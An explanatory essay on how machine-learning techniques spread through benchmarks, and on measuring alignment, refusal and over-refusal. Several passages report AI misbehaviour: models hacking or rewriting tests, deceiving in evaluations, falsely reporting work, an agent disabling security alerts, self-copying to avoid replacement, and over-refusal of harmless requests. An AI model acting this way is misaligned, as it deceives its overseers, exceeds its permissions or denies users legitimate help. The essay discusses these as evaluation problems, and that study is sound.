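# Benchmark-driven adoption in machine learning and the lack of agreed alignment metrics

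## What is benchmark-driven adoption, and what counts as an alignment fix?

Benchmark-driven adoption is the spread of a machine-learning technique because it raises a score that other researchers trust and can reproduce. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program, called a model, gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Since the late 1980s, machine-learning researchers have judged new methods largely by comparing scores. An alignment fix is a change to a model's training or deployment meant to make the model behave as its developers and users intend. Whether such fixes would spread as quickly as ordinary techniques depends partly on whether researchers can measure alignment as convincingly as they measure, say, accuracy at reading handwriting.

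### Benchmarks, metrics and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, called the metric. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split in two, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model must name the digit in each image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images it gets right. For some years, researchers used MNIST to show that new techniques worked. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent, and researchers now treat the benchmark as solved.

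A benchmark score is informative because the model is tested on data it did not learn from. Developers may use the training set, the part of the data from which the model learns, however they like. They use the held-out test set only for scoring, so a model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly. Suppose a model f gives the answer f(xᵢ) to test item xᵢ, whose correct answer is yᵢ, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Its score over n items is the average penalty, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Researchers use this to estimate the expected error, the average penalty on fresh items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for a good estimate: the test items played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Data contamination violates the first condition. *International AI Safety Report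 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training on benchmark questions that later serve as the test, which inflates scores.

Even a clean score supports a claim only about items like those in the test. To conclude from "this model answers these questions correctly" that "this model is honest", a researcher also has to argue that the test has construct validity, meaning that its questions do measure honesty.

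A benchmark also has to be shared. Orr and Kang (2024) use a definition on which a dataset and a metric count as a benchmark once a community of researchers has adopted them as a common way to compare methods. A set of questions about honesty is easy to write, but raising the score on it won't help a technique spread unless other groups use the same questions and care about the result.

### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

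"AI safety" covers several problems that call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sorts them by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

- **Misuse:** the user is the adversary. A hacker, for example, gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure.
- **Mistakes:** nobody is. An AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
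- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it has learned that they are wrong.

They add a fourth area, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault, but it matters little here. Their definition uses "knowingly" very broadly. The word covers learned biases and harm that the system does not try to hide, and it does not imply consciousness.

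Developers counter misuse with safeguards such as trained refusal or filters on inputs and outputs. An obvious metric for a safeguard is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend remedies that include standard safety engineering and a more capable model. Misalignment is harder to address with either approach, because an aligned model pursues what its developers and users intend whether or not it is being observed.

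Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not sharp. For example, a model may give the wrong date for a treaty because it never learned the right one, which is an everyday error. If it did learn the right date but still gives the wrong one, the error is closer to misalignment. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single AI model, includes a test for the second kind of error, which looks for outputs that contradict knowledge the model retained from training. The wrong date looks the same in both cases, so a count of false statements mixes ignorance with dishonesty. The count can fall because the model has learned more history, even if it is no more honest.

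Trained refusal is an awkward case for a different reason. It is meant to stop misuse, but developers train it into the model at the same late stage as the rest of its behaviour. Its history therefore offers some evidence of how alignment fixes spread, though a high refusal rate is much weaker evidence of whether the same model will report that it failed to finish a task.

### Capability and propensity

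These categories rest on a distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say roughly that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. A propensity is a behavioural tendency. A model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so has the capability without the propensity. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, prefer the term "propensities" to "misalignment" because they consider it more flexible and less loaded.

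Capability is easier to score than alignment because more of it is better. Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The probability of success always rises with θ.

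Many propensities, by contrast, can be too low or too high. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model choosing between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model that goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one that takes the sure $10 both do worse on average than one that chooses the middle option. The paper models the probability of success by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescaling the product to peak at 1. Success is likely when the propensity θ lies between the lower limit l and the upper limit u. Refusal is similar, because a model can refuse too little and help attackers, or refuse too much and turn away harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.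 A leaderboard that simply rewarded more refusal would put a model that declines everything at the top.

The method has had some success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other of a trait, and a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. But the traits were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a willingness to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about, and the researchers designed easy questions to isolate each one. A tendency to mislead an overseer is much harder to isolate. The measurements are also still coarse. When Romero and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities, they had a language model judge the right band for each test item without seeing the band the item's generator had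 intended. The two bands matched exactly at both ends on 30.5 per cent of 8,374 items, and were within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent.

The choice of test situations also matters, because a propensity is a rate across situations and changes with the mix. By contrast, one clear success under fair conditions is strong evidence of a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize existing tests for reducing propensity to a single figure, which they say confuses it with capability when some situations are harder than others. For example, a model may deceive no one in a test only because it is bad at deception.

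Many tests describe a situation to the model instead of building it, which takes less work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a prompt that tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid retirement. An agent, meaning a model with tools that can act over many steps, would instead see lunch plans in a chat channel, a fire-safety policy, and a cheerful email about a new version, and would have to work out from these that it was being replaced. It would also have file access and many possible actions, rather than a choice of yes or no. They conclude that answers to such prompts are unlikely to represent what agents do, though they present this as a preliminary case and grant that the empirical question remains open.

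Richer simulations help, but deployment conditions keep changing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent in an open environment meets counterparties that no tester can list in advance, so results from past data become outdated. Deployers who know less about operating conditions have to rely more on capability in their evaluations. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder.

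### The argument in premises

The case for doubting that alignment fixes will spread like other techniques runs as follows.

1. Techniques spread fast when they raise a trusted number.
2. Alignment has no number that is both trusted and hard to game.
3. So the fast spread of ordinary techniques is weak evidence that alignment fixes would spread fast.

The field's own habits support Premise 1. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every existing criticism of benchmarks, including that they invite gaming, but still holds that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt his phrase, the "iron rule," for this competition, in which a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best existing score.

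OpenAI's own account supports premise 2. The company, which makes ChatGPT, says it cannot put a model in every situation it might encounter, so it relies on proxies: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. A dispute in September 2026 illustrated the difficulty of comparing models without an agreed measure of alignment. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model available as well as the most intelligent. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, asked how the company defined "aligned" and why it thought Astra more aligned than Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic.

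"Trusted" and "hard to game" are separate requirements, and a measure can fail either one. If nobody trusts a sound test, good fixes go unused. A trusted test that is easy to game is arguably worse, because techniques that raise the score without improving the model would then spread quickly. Measurability may also affect progress before a technique is adopted. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

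This conclusion removes one reason to expect alignment fixes to spread quickly, the analogy with ordinary techniques, but leaves open how fast they will spread. Premise 1 gives one sufficient cause of rapid spread, and there may be others. Concluding that alignment fixes will spread slowly requires a further premise, that only a trusted number leads developers to adopt a technique quickly.

### The optimist's reply

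Optimists deny that addition, arguing that many alignment failures are visible to users and cause them problems. A coding model wastes its user's time if it rewrites the tests instead of repairing the program, or reports work it never did. Users complain or switch to another product, which gives the developer a reason to measure how often the failure occurs, train against it and check that it has become less frequent. On this view, developers need a usable measure for each failure as it turns up, but not a measure of alignment as a whole.

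The reasoning predates today's chatbots. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, attributed Shah's optimism largely to his expectations that AI would develop fairly gradually and that researchers would correct safety problems as they came up. Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, later became the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on misuse and misalignment. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records his "extremely rough" guess of about a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional intervention from longtermists. A more recent optimist, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, lists several failures in *Alignment is not solved* (2026): Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked test cases, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. He still finds that alignment increasingly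 looks solvable. His examples fit the optimist's case in at least one respect, because people noticed the problems.

Developers sometimes behave as the reply predicts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Another case that OpenAI disclosed was recognizable as a failure without a theory of alignment. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them.

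If the reply is right, premise 2 is true only temporarily, because the numbers will become available as failures occur. Premise 1 may not matter much either, because a fix can spread without a leaderboard if customers prefer the product that has it.

This argument applies only to failures that are visible and costly. OpenAI's tests missed the long-task failures, and the company learned of them only once the model was in use. A wrong answer that satisfies the person checking it draws no complaint. Optimists can respond that under gradual development the clumsy, visible failures come first, and that fixes for them may also work on the subtle ones. That is possible, but it depends on how training generalises, which user complaints cannot establish. OpenAI's account also describes a developer fixing its own model, which is a smaller step than adoption across an industry. A rival with different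 customers may face no such pressure.

Premise 1 depends on how a better score leads researchers to adopt a technique. Premise 2 depends on how researchers score refusal and honesty, whether safety benchmarks measure a distinct property and agree with one another, and whether a model can score better on them without being safer. If developers and buyers ignore safety results, even a sound metric will not lead to adoption in the way premise 1 describes. The most direct test of the optimist's reply is what made developers adopt the alignment fixes that have already spread. Organising alignment research around improving a number would be an attempt to make premise 2 false. The conclusion, point 3, has to be judged on how quickly future fixes would spread.

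## How does a better score lead researchers to adopt a technique?

The usual explanation is the common task method, in which an organiser sets a benchmark and many groups compete on it. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) dates the formal version to the mid-1980s, when researchers in language processing and biometrics began entering contests with predefined metrics. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ultimately paid for many of these contests and sometimes gave the winners further grants. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the agency had the authority and money to make the method the norm in AI research. Individual researchers also helped the practice grow. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, a graduate student named David Aha created the UCI repository, from which anyone could download standard datasets.

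### From shared data to a new baseline

Adoption starts with a shared benchmark, which lets anyone settle a dispute between two methods by running both. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, stresses that the metric reduces a whole research contribution to essentially one number, which a community can then care intensely about improving.

Everyone else learns from a public result that a better method exists. According to Donoho, Mark Liberman, a language-processing expert at the University of Pennsylvania, saw this effect in some of the earliest contests. Entrants adjusted their models and submitted new answers in quick succession, and performance improved much faster than before.

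Rivals also need an easy way to copy the winner, and Donoho thinks this is what contests most often lack. Entrants in the $1 million Netflix Challenge did not widely share their code. Some DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret, so the others learned the ranking but not necessarily how the winner had done it. Where researchers share data, code and a common challenge, a reader can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho remembers when readers had to piece a method together from a paper and kept running into undocumented steps, and experienced researchers came to doubt most of what other groups reported.

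Researchers pursue better scores partly for credit, since a record on a well-known benchmark is easy to publish and easy for a hiring committee to understand. The drawback, according to the researchers Koch and Peterson, is that when only a record score earns a high-status publication, the safest choice is to improve a proven method a little rather than invent a new one (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review of problems in AI evaluation).

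Finally, the technique becomes part of the baseline, the standard version against which researchers compare the next idea. A researcher who starts from that baseline adopts the technique without deciding to. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. The original design applied a step called layer normalization after each main block of computation. By 2021 every current implementation applied it before the block because training worked better that way, and Narang and colleagues built the change into their baseline.

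Donoho goes further and attributes the pace of recent AI progress more to these practices than to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He presents this as an opinion, and it is hard to test because the practices spread while computing power, another plausible cause, was also growing. He roughly estimates that the world's computing power grew perhaps 10,000-fold after the smartphone era began.

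### AlexNet on ImageNet, 2012

The rise of deep learning is the most famous case. Entrants in the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, competed to classify photographs. AlexNet, a deep neural network, won in 2012. Its developers presented it that December at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the field's main meetings. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers fared in the shift to deep learning, calls AlexNet's error rate a breakthrough and treats 2013 as the first year of the new paradigm. That year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning.

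The score mattered because many researchers had been unwilling to take neural networks seriously. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around them and says that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood. Without such benchmarks, he says, acceptance might have come many years later or not at all. Other approaches then quickly became less popular. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* lists boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines among those that faded after the deep learning boom around 2014.

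AlexNet is good evidence that a trusted score can overturn a field's preferences within about two years, but much weaker evidence that the winning technique was the best one. The contest ranked complete systems, so entrants had to infer which part of the winner to copy. Donoho argues that other architectures, easier to explain and needing far less computing power, could have delivered the same improvement, and that one of them might have attracted the investment instead if someone had entered it in 2012. Koch and Peterson attribute the decline of the rival methods partly to the narrowness of the benchmarks. Deep learning scores rise reliably with more data and computing power, so contests that reward only the score favour deep learning.

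### Perplexity

Researchers who train language models have a number of their own, which lies behind both the second case and most of the evidence against premise 1. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives a probability to every token that might come next. On a held-out text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better.

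Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. Their average, 1.386, is the loss, and the perplexity is e^1.386, or 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) reports a higher loss of 3.1980 for a small model, which corresponds to a perplexity of 24.48.

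Held-out perplexity is hard to game because the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens must add up to 1. A model can raise the probability of one token only by lowering the probability of others, and it has to assign them without access to the token that comes next. Overconfidence also raises the expected loss. Suppose "yes" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time and "no" follows it 30 per cent of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. If it gives "yes" 0.9, the loss rises to 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each word 0.5. The true probabilities always give the lowest expected loss. Perplexity is also measured on existing text, so a model cannot improve its score by flattering a judge.

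A developer can still inflate the score by training on the test text, or by splitting text into shorter tokens, which are easier to predict one at a time and so improve the per-token score. Organisers can forbid both by fixing the data and the tokens, but it is hard to rule out that a model was trained on the test text when that text is on the public web.

A metric that is hard to game may still measure the wrong thing. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. Narang and colleagues compared perplexity with later performance across many versions of the Transformer. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a set of language-understanding tasks, 0.80 for summarising and 0.69 for answering factual questions from memory. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, found worse mismatches between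 loss and benchmark accuracy. One change to how the model weighs earlier tokens raised loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut average accuracy on twelve benchmarks by 16 percentage points. Another raised loss by 3.0 per cent but cut accuracy by only 6 points. The mismatches were concentrated in changes of this type, so they do not show that loss is unreliable in general.

### Muon, from a speed contest to production models

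The second case began in 2024, when Keller Jordan ran a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* contains a copy of the rules and of the records up to 10 November 2024. Entrants had to train a model with 124 million active parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a loss of 3.28, or a perplexity of about 26.6, on held-out text from a web-text dataset called FineWeb. Everyone used the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the only change they could make to the data was how much the model read at a time.

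| Date in 2024 | Record, in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 45 | Starting point |
| 6 June | 31.4 | Newer architecture, tuned learning rate |
| 4 October | 24.9 | Muon introduced |
| 11 October | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon |
| 14 October | 15.2 | Padded embeddings, newer architecture |
| 18 October | 13.1 | Muon's extra work spread across the processors |
| 18 October | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software used for training |
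| 10 November | 7.23 | Last of several further changes |

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, the long-standing default, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats the changes to a whole layer as a matrix G, which can be factored as USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the size of the change along each one. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which makes the sizes nearly equal, so a few directions no longer dominate. It computes this approximation with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, because finding U and V exactly would take too long. According to the contest page, Muon added less than 2 per cent to the running time and cut the data needed to reach the same loss by about a third.

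The contest made it easy to credit Muon for the improvement. On 4 October the record fell by 21 per cent, and the entry listed one main change. The comparison was also harder to rig than one in an ordinary paper, because the time to beat was a record that other entrants had an incentive to improve. A rival who could get the same result from a better-tuned AdamW could have switched back and taken the record. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying that he sees no relationship between publishing good-looking results for an optimizer and whether it works, and that he trusts only speedruns. The contest page also invited record-setters to announce their results and collect the "clout", and Jordan promised to repost them.

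Results from a small model trained for a few minutes might still not apply to a large one, and according to the contest page, some of the contest's methods probably would not scale. In early 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported that Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the training computation. Moonshot had adjusted the size of Muon's updates and added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, then trained a model of 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. Within about a year of the first record, developers had used Muon or a variant to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5.

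Muon also became easier to adopt. PyTorch now includes it, with both Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of setting the update size. Moonshot's lets developers reuse settings already tuned for AdamW. By September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) described Muon as increasingly common in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

A good score gave developers a reason to try Muon on large models, but making it work there still took engineering and some luck. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to the software of the time, which happened to divide the work among processors in a way that suited Muon, and partly to a model design made up mostly of small matrices. Later versions of the software no longer divided the work that way. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model trained with Muon throughout, describes three problems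 that its developers had to solve, including certain internal values growing out of control.

The score also didn't show why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) argues that random sizes, or the original sizes in inverted order, do just as well as Muon's nearly equal ones. If this is right, the change of optimizer did improve the contest score, but the usual explanation of why it helped is wrong.

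Other techniques from the contest have spread unevenly. Willison (2026) reproduces a January 2026 note about nanochat, a low-cost training program by Andrej Karpathy. According to the note, training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and slightly exceeding its score cost about $73 in 2026. The note says many of the latest improvements came from the speed contest, though newer hardware accounts for part of the saving. The contest record fell from about 3 minutes in January 2025 to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the latest gains had not appeared outside the contest's own code.

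### Gains that did not transfer

Muon and AlexNet are famous because they succeeded. Many other techniques beat a benchmark in their first paper but were not widely adopted, and a fair test of premise 1 has to count them too.

Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer and tested them in the same set-up, on a model of about 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were small, added parameters, slowed training, or were first developed in the same code used for the tests. To check for mistakes, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, all confirming that the new version was correct.

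The researchers kept the training settings fixed, which could handicap a technique that needs different ones. They tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They concluded that improvements often fail to carry over from one implementation to another, and noted that this would explain why few of the techniques had spread widely.

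The pattern has held for newer techniques. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent compared 19 of them with the same 1.2-billion-parameter baseline model. Only two produced gains that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing so many at once. At 3 billion parameters, one of those two failed to train in all three attempts. The researchers did not choose the techniques at random or tune the settings for each one, so the exact success rate means little. But their baseline included SwiGLU, one of the few changes that had helped in the 2021 study's independent tests, and by then a standard choice.

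Optimizers have a similar record. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, investigated why AdamW remained dominant even though many papers reported optimizers that trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. They compared it with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer's settings separately. Much of the reported speedup came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied set-up, tuning only AdamW's learning rate, which controls the size of each step, made training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the best was only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

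Muon was among the best optimizers. It did best when the amount of training data was modest for the model's size, but two others overtook it when the ratio of data to parameters was at least eight times the usual. Wen and colleagues also discuss a comparison by Semenov and colleagues in which a different pair of optimizers beat Muon. They suspect the results differ mainly because of batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The most carefully tuned runs in Semenov and colleagues' study used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues' runs used at least 400,000. If they are right about batch size, two careful teams with different hardware can measure the same quantity and still disagree about which optimizer is best.

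These figures are hard to reconcile with Moonshot's claim that Muon nearly halves the compute needed for training. Wen and colleagues point out that Moonshot had tested only the ordinary ratio of data to parameters. But their largest model was far smaller than the production models that use Muon, so they did not show that the advantage disappears at production scale. Developers may have adopted a useful technique because of an inflated number. That is still benchmark-driven adoption, but it makes a technique's fast spread poor evidence of how large an improvement it is.

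Other tools spread without a leaderboard. Donoho describes Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells. A biologist he was working with first wondered whether to trust it, but a few meetings later told him that Seurat was everywhere and that nobody would take him seriously without it. Donoho looked at several competitors and concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to install, rerun and apply to new data, and because it made attractive plots. Savings in memory or time can help a tool spread too, since developers can measure them on their own machines. Muon also benefits from saving memory, because it keeps one running average for each parameter while AdamW keeps two.

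Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. A better score in the inventor's own paper seldom leads to wide adoption, even where everyone accepts the metric. Techniques spread fast when other people can reproduce the gain and still get it in their own systems. The failures also weaken the argument's main comparison, between alignment fixes and ordinary techniques, because most ordinary techniques do not spread fast. AlexNet and Muon are rare successes, so they are a poor basis for predicting how fast alignment fixes will spread.

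### Conditions under which a number speeds adoption

Comparing the successes with the failures suggests six conditions. None is strictly necessary, as Seurat shows, but each removes a reason to wait.

1. **Researchers agree on the number.** A sponsor can bring this about, as DARPA did, and so can a dataset that enough people already use. Agreement on the metric alone is not enough if each paper chooses its own baseline and settings.

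2. **It is cheap to measure.** By November 2024 an entrant in the speed contest could test an idea in under ten minutes on one eight-processor machine. To compare optimizers fairly, Wen and colleagues used 128 specialised chips and repeated searches over the settings, which few sceptics could afford to do for themselves.

3. **Other people get the same result.** Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times with different random starting points, and its average accuracy ranged from 48.15 to 48.53 per cent. Several of the improvements they tested were no larger than that range. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should judge ideas before scores, adds that the choice of test set often decides which method looks superior.

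4. **It is hard to game.** Perplexity meets this condition better than most metrics. A claimed speed-up meets it badly, because it is a ratio, and a researcher can improve it by neglecting the baseline. Nobody needs to intend this, since people naturally spend more time tuning their own invention.

5. **It tracks something that users or funders want.** Wen and colleagues report that pretraining made up more than 95 per cent of the cost of training one large model, DeepSeek V3. A developer that trusts even a 10 per cent saving has an obvious reason to take it. DARPA's grants gave contestants a similar incentive before there was much of a market.

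6. **It can credit a technique, and not only a whole model.** The speed contest came close, because many records came from one or two named changes to shared code. Commercial leaderboards usually rank finished models whose developers changed many things at once and published few of them. A competitor can learn from such a ranking that another company's model scores better on a safety test without learning which part of its training to copy.

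## How are refusal and honesty scored?

Refusal is one of the easier safety behaviours to score, because a tester mostly has to decide whether each reply gave real help. Honesty is harder, because the tester also has to tell a lie from a mistake.

### From harmful prompts to a refusal rate

A refusal test starts with a list of harmful prompts. HarmBench, for example, has 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. The tester gives each prompt to the model, and a grader, often another model, labels the reply safe or unsafe. A model that declines 380 of the 400 has a refusal rate of 95 per cent.

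Testers can run the same list of requests in different ways. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods, or techniques for getting round a refusal, to its requests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) set out to standardise such tests in *HELM Safety* and ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models. Their leaderboard sends the HarmBench requests without any attack and uses a different grader, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Two HarmBench refusal rates may therefore not be comparable.

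The grader's accuracy matters most when models rarely give harmful replies. Searching replies for phrases like "I can't help" is easy, but it fails when a model apologises and then supplies the instructions anyway. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) instead uses expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety, each with its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply. A panel of language models answers the questions. This is more precise, but the judges still make mistakes. In an invented example, a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and the grader catches 90 per cent of those replies but also mistakes 3 per cent of refusals for compliance. The measured compliance rate will be about 4.7 per cent, and more than half of the replies counted as compliance will be refusals.

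Small samples add noise. With 400 prompts and a true refusal rate of 95 per cent, chance can move the result by about 2 points in either direction. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges uncertainty from the choice of prompts, from grader errors and from models that answer the same prompt differently each time. Its prompts are also artificial, and each is sent on its own, whereas a real attacker can continue the conversation.

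A model that refuses a request once may comply when asked again. Arena, a company known for ranking models by users' blind votes, published its first safety ranking for agents on 3 December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models worked in a sandbox with no internet connection, and another model graded the results. On average, they complied in about 15 per cent of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8 per cent of requests.

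MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, complied in 44.2 per cent of runs, but it complied at least once in five tries on 68.3 per cent of requests. If every run had been an independent 44.2 per cent chance, the second figure would have been about 95 per cent. The gap suggests that the model refuses some requests fairly consistently and accepts others fairly consistently, so a single average hides which requests get through. Testers also have to choose whether to report the success rate for one attempt or for several. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that an attack on a model's chemical or biological safeguards succeeds within one attempt, though the chance within five would matter more to a patient attacker.

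Agents create a further problem because they can act before they reply. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5 per cent of cases the model took an action before refusing. A grader who read only the final message would count these as refusals. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for those that began with text. But a model that is going to refuse has little reason to start with a tool, so this difference doesn't show that making a model write first would make it safer.

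### Why testers added harmless prompts

*Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard that the data company Scale AI retired in January 2025, ranked models only by how many of 1,000 harmful prompts produced a seriously harmful reply. A model that refused every prompt would therefore have come first.

Over-refusal was already common by then. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) tested models with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". The paper attributed such errors to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to particular words instead of to what the user wants. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, affected how much the models refused, but not consistently enough to remove either over-refusal or unsafe compliance without risking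 the other.

XSTest combines harmless and unsafe prompts, 450 in all, so a tester can see both when a model refuses harmless requests and when it answers unsafe ones. With so few prompts, it soon became too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* listing gives results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the top. *OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates many more harmless prompts. It uses a definition of over-refusal taken from several large developers: refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer exists.

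Applying that definition still requires judgment. In one of the paper's borderline examples, a person who claims to run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A safe and useful answer exists, so a refusal counts as an error, but a shoplifter could send the same message. The tester has to decide that the benefit to shopkeepers outweighs the help to thieves, and another tester could set a slightly different threshold.

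Scale AI's FORTRESS tests for both errors by pairing every adversarial prompt with a benign one on a related subject. It gives each model an average risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100, with lower being better. The two scores can differ widely. In 2025, Knight and colleagues reported a risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 66.29 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scale AI prints the over-refusal score in brackets beside the risk score, so readers can weigh the two, but it ranks models by risk, which favours caution.

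### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combined both kinds of error into one score. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five component evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal because of the nature of the harms.

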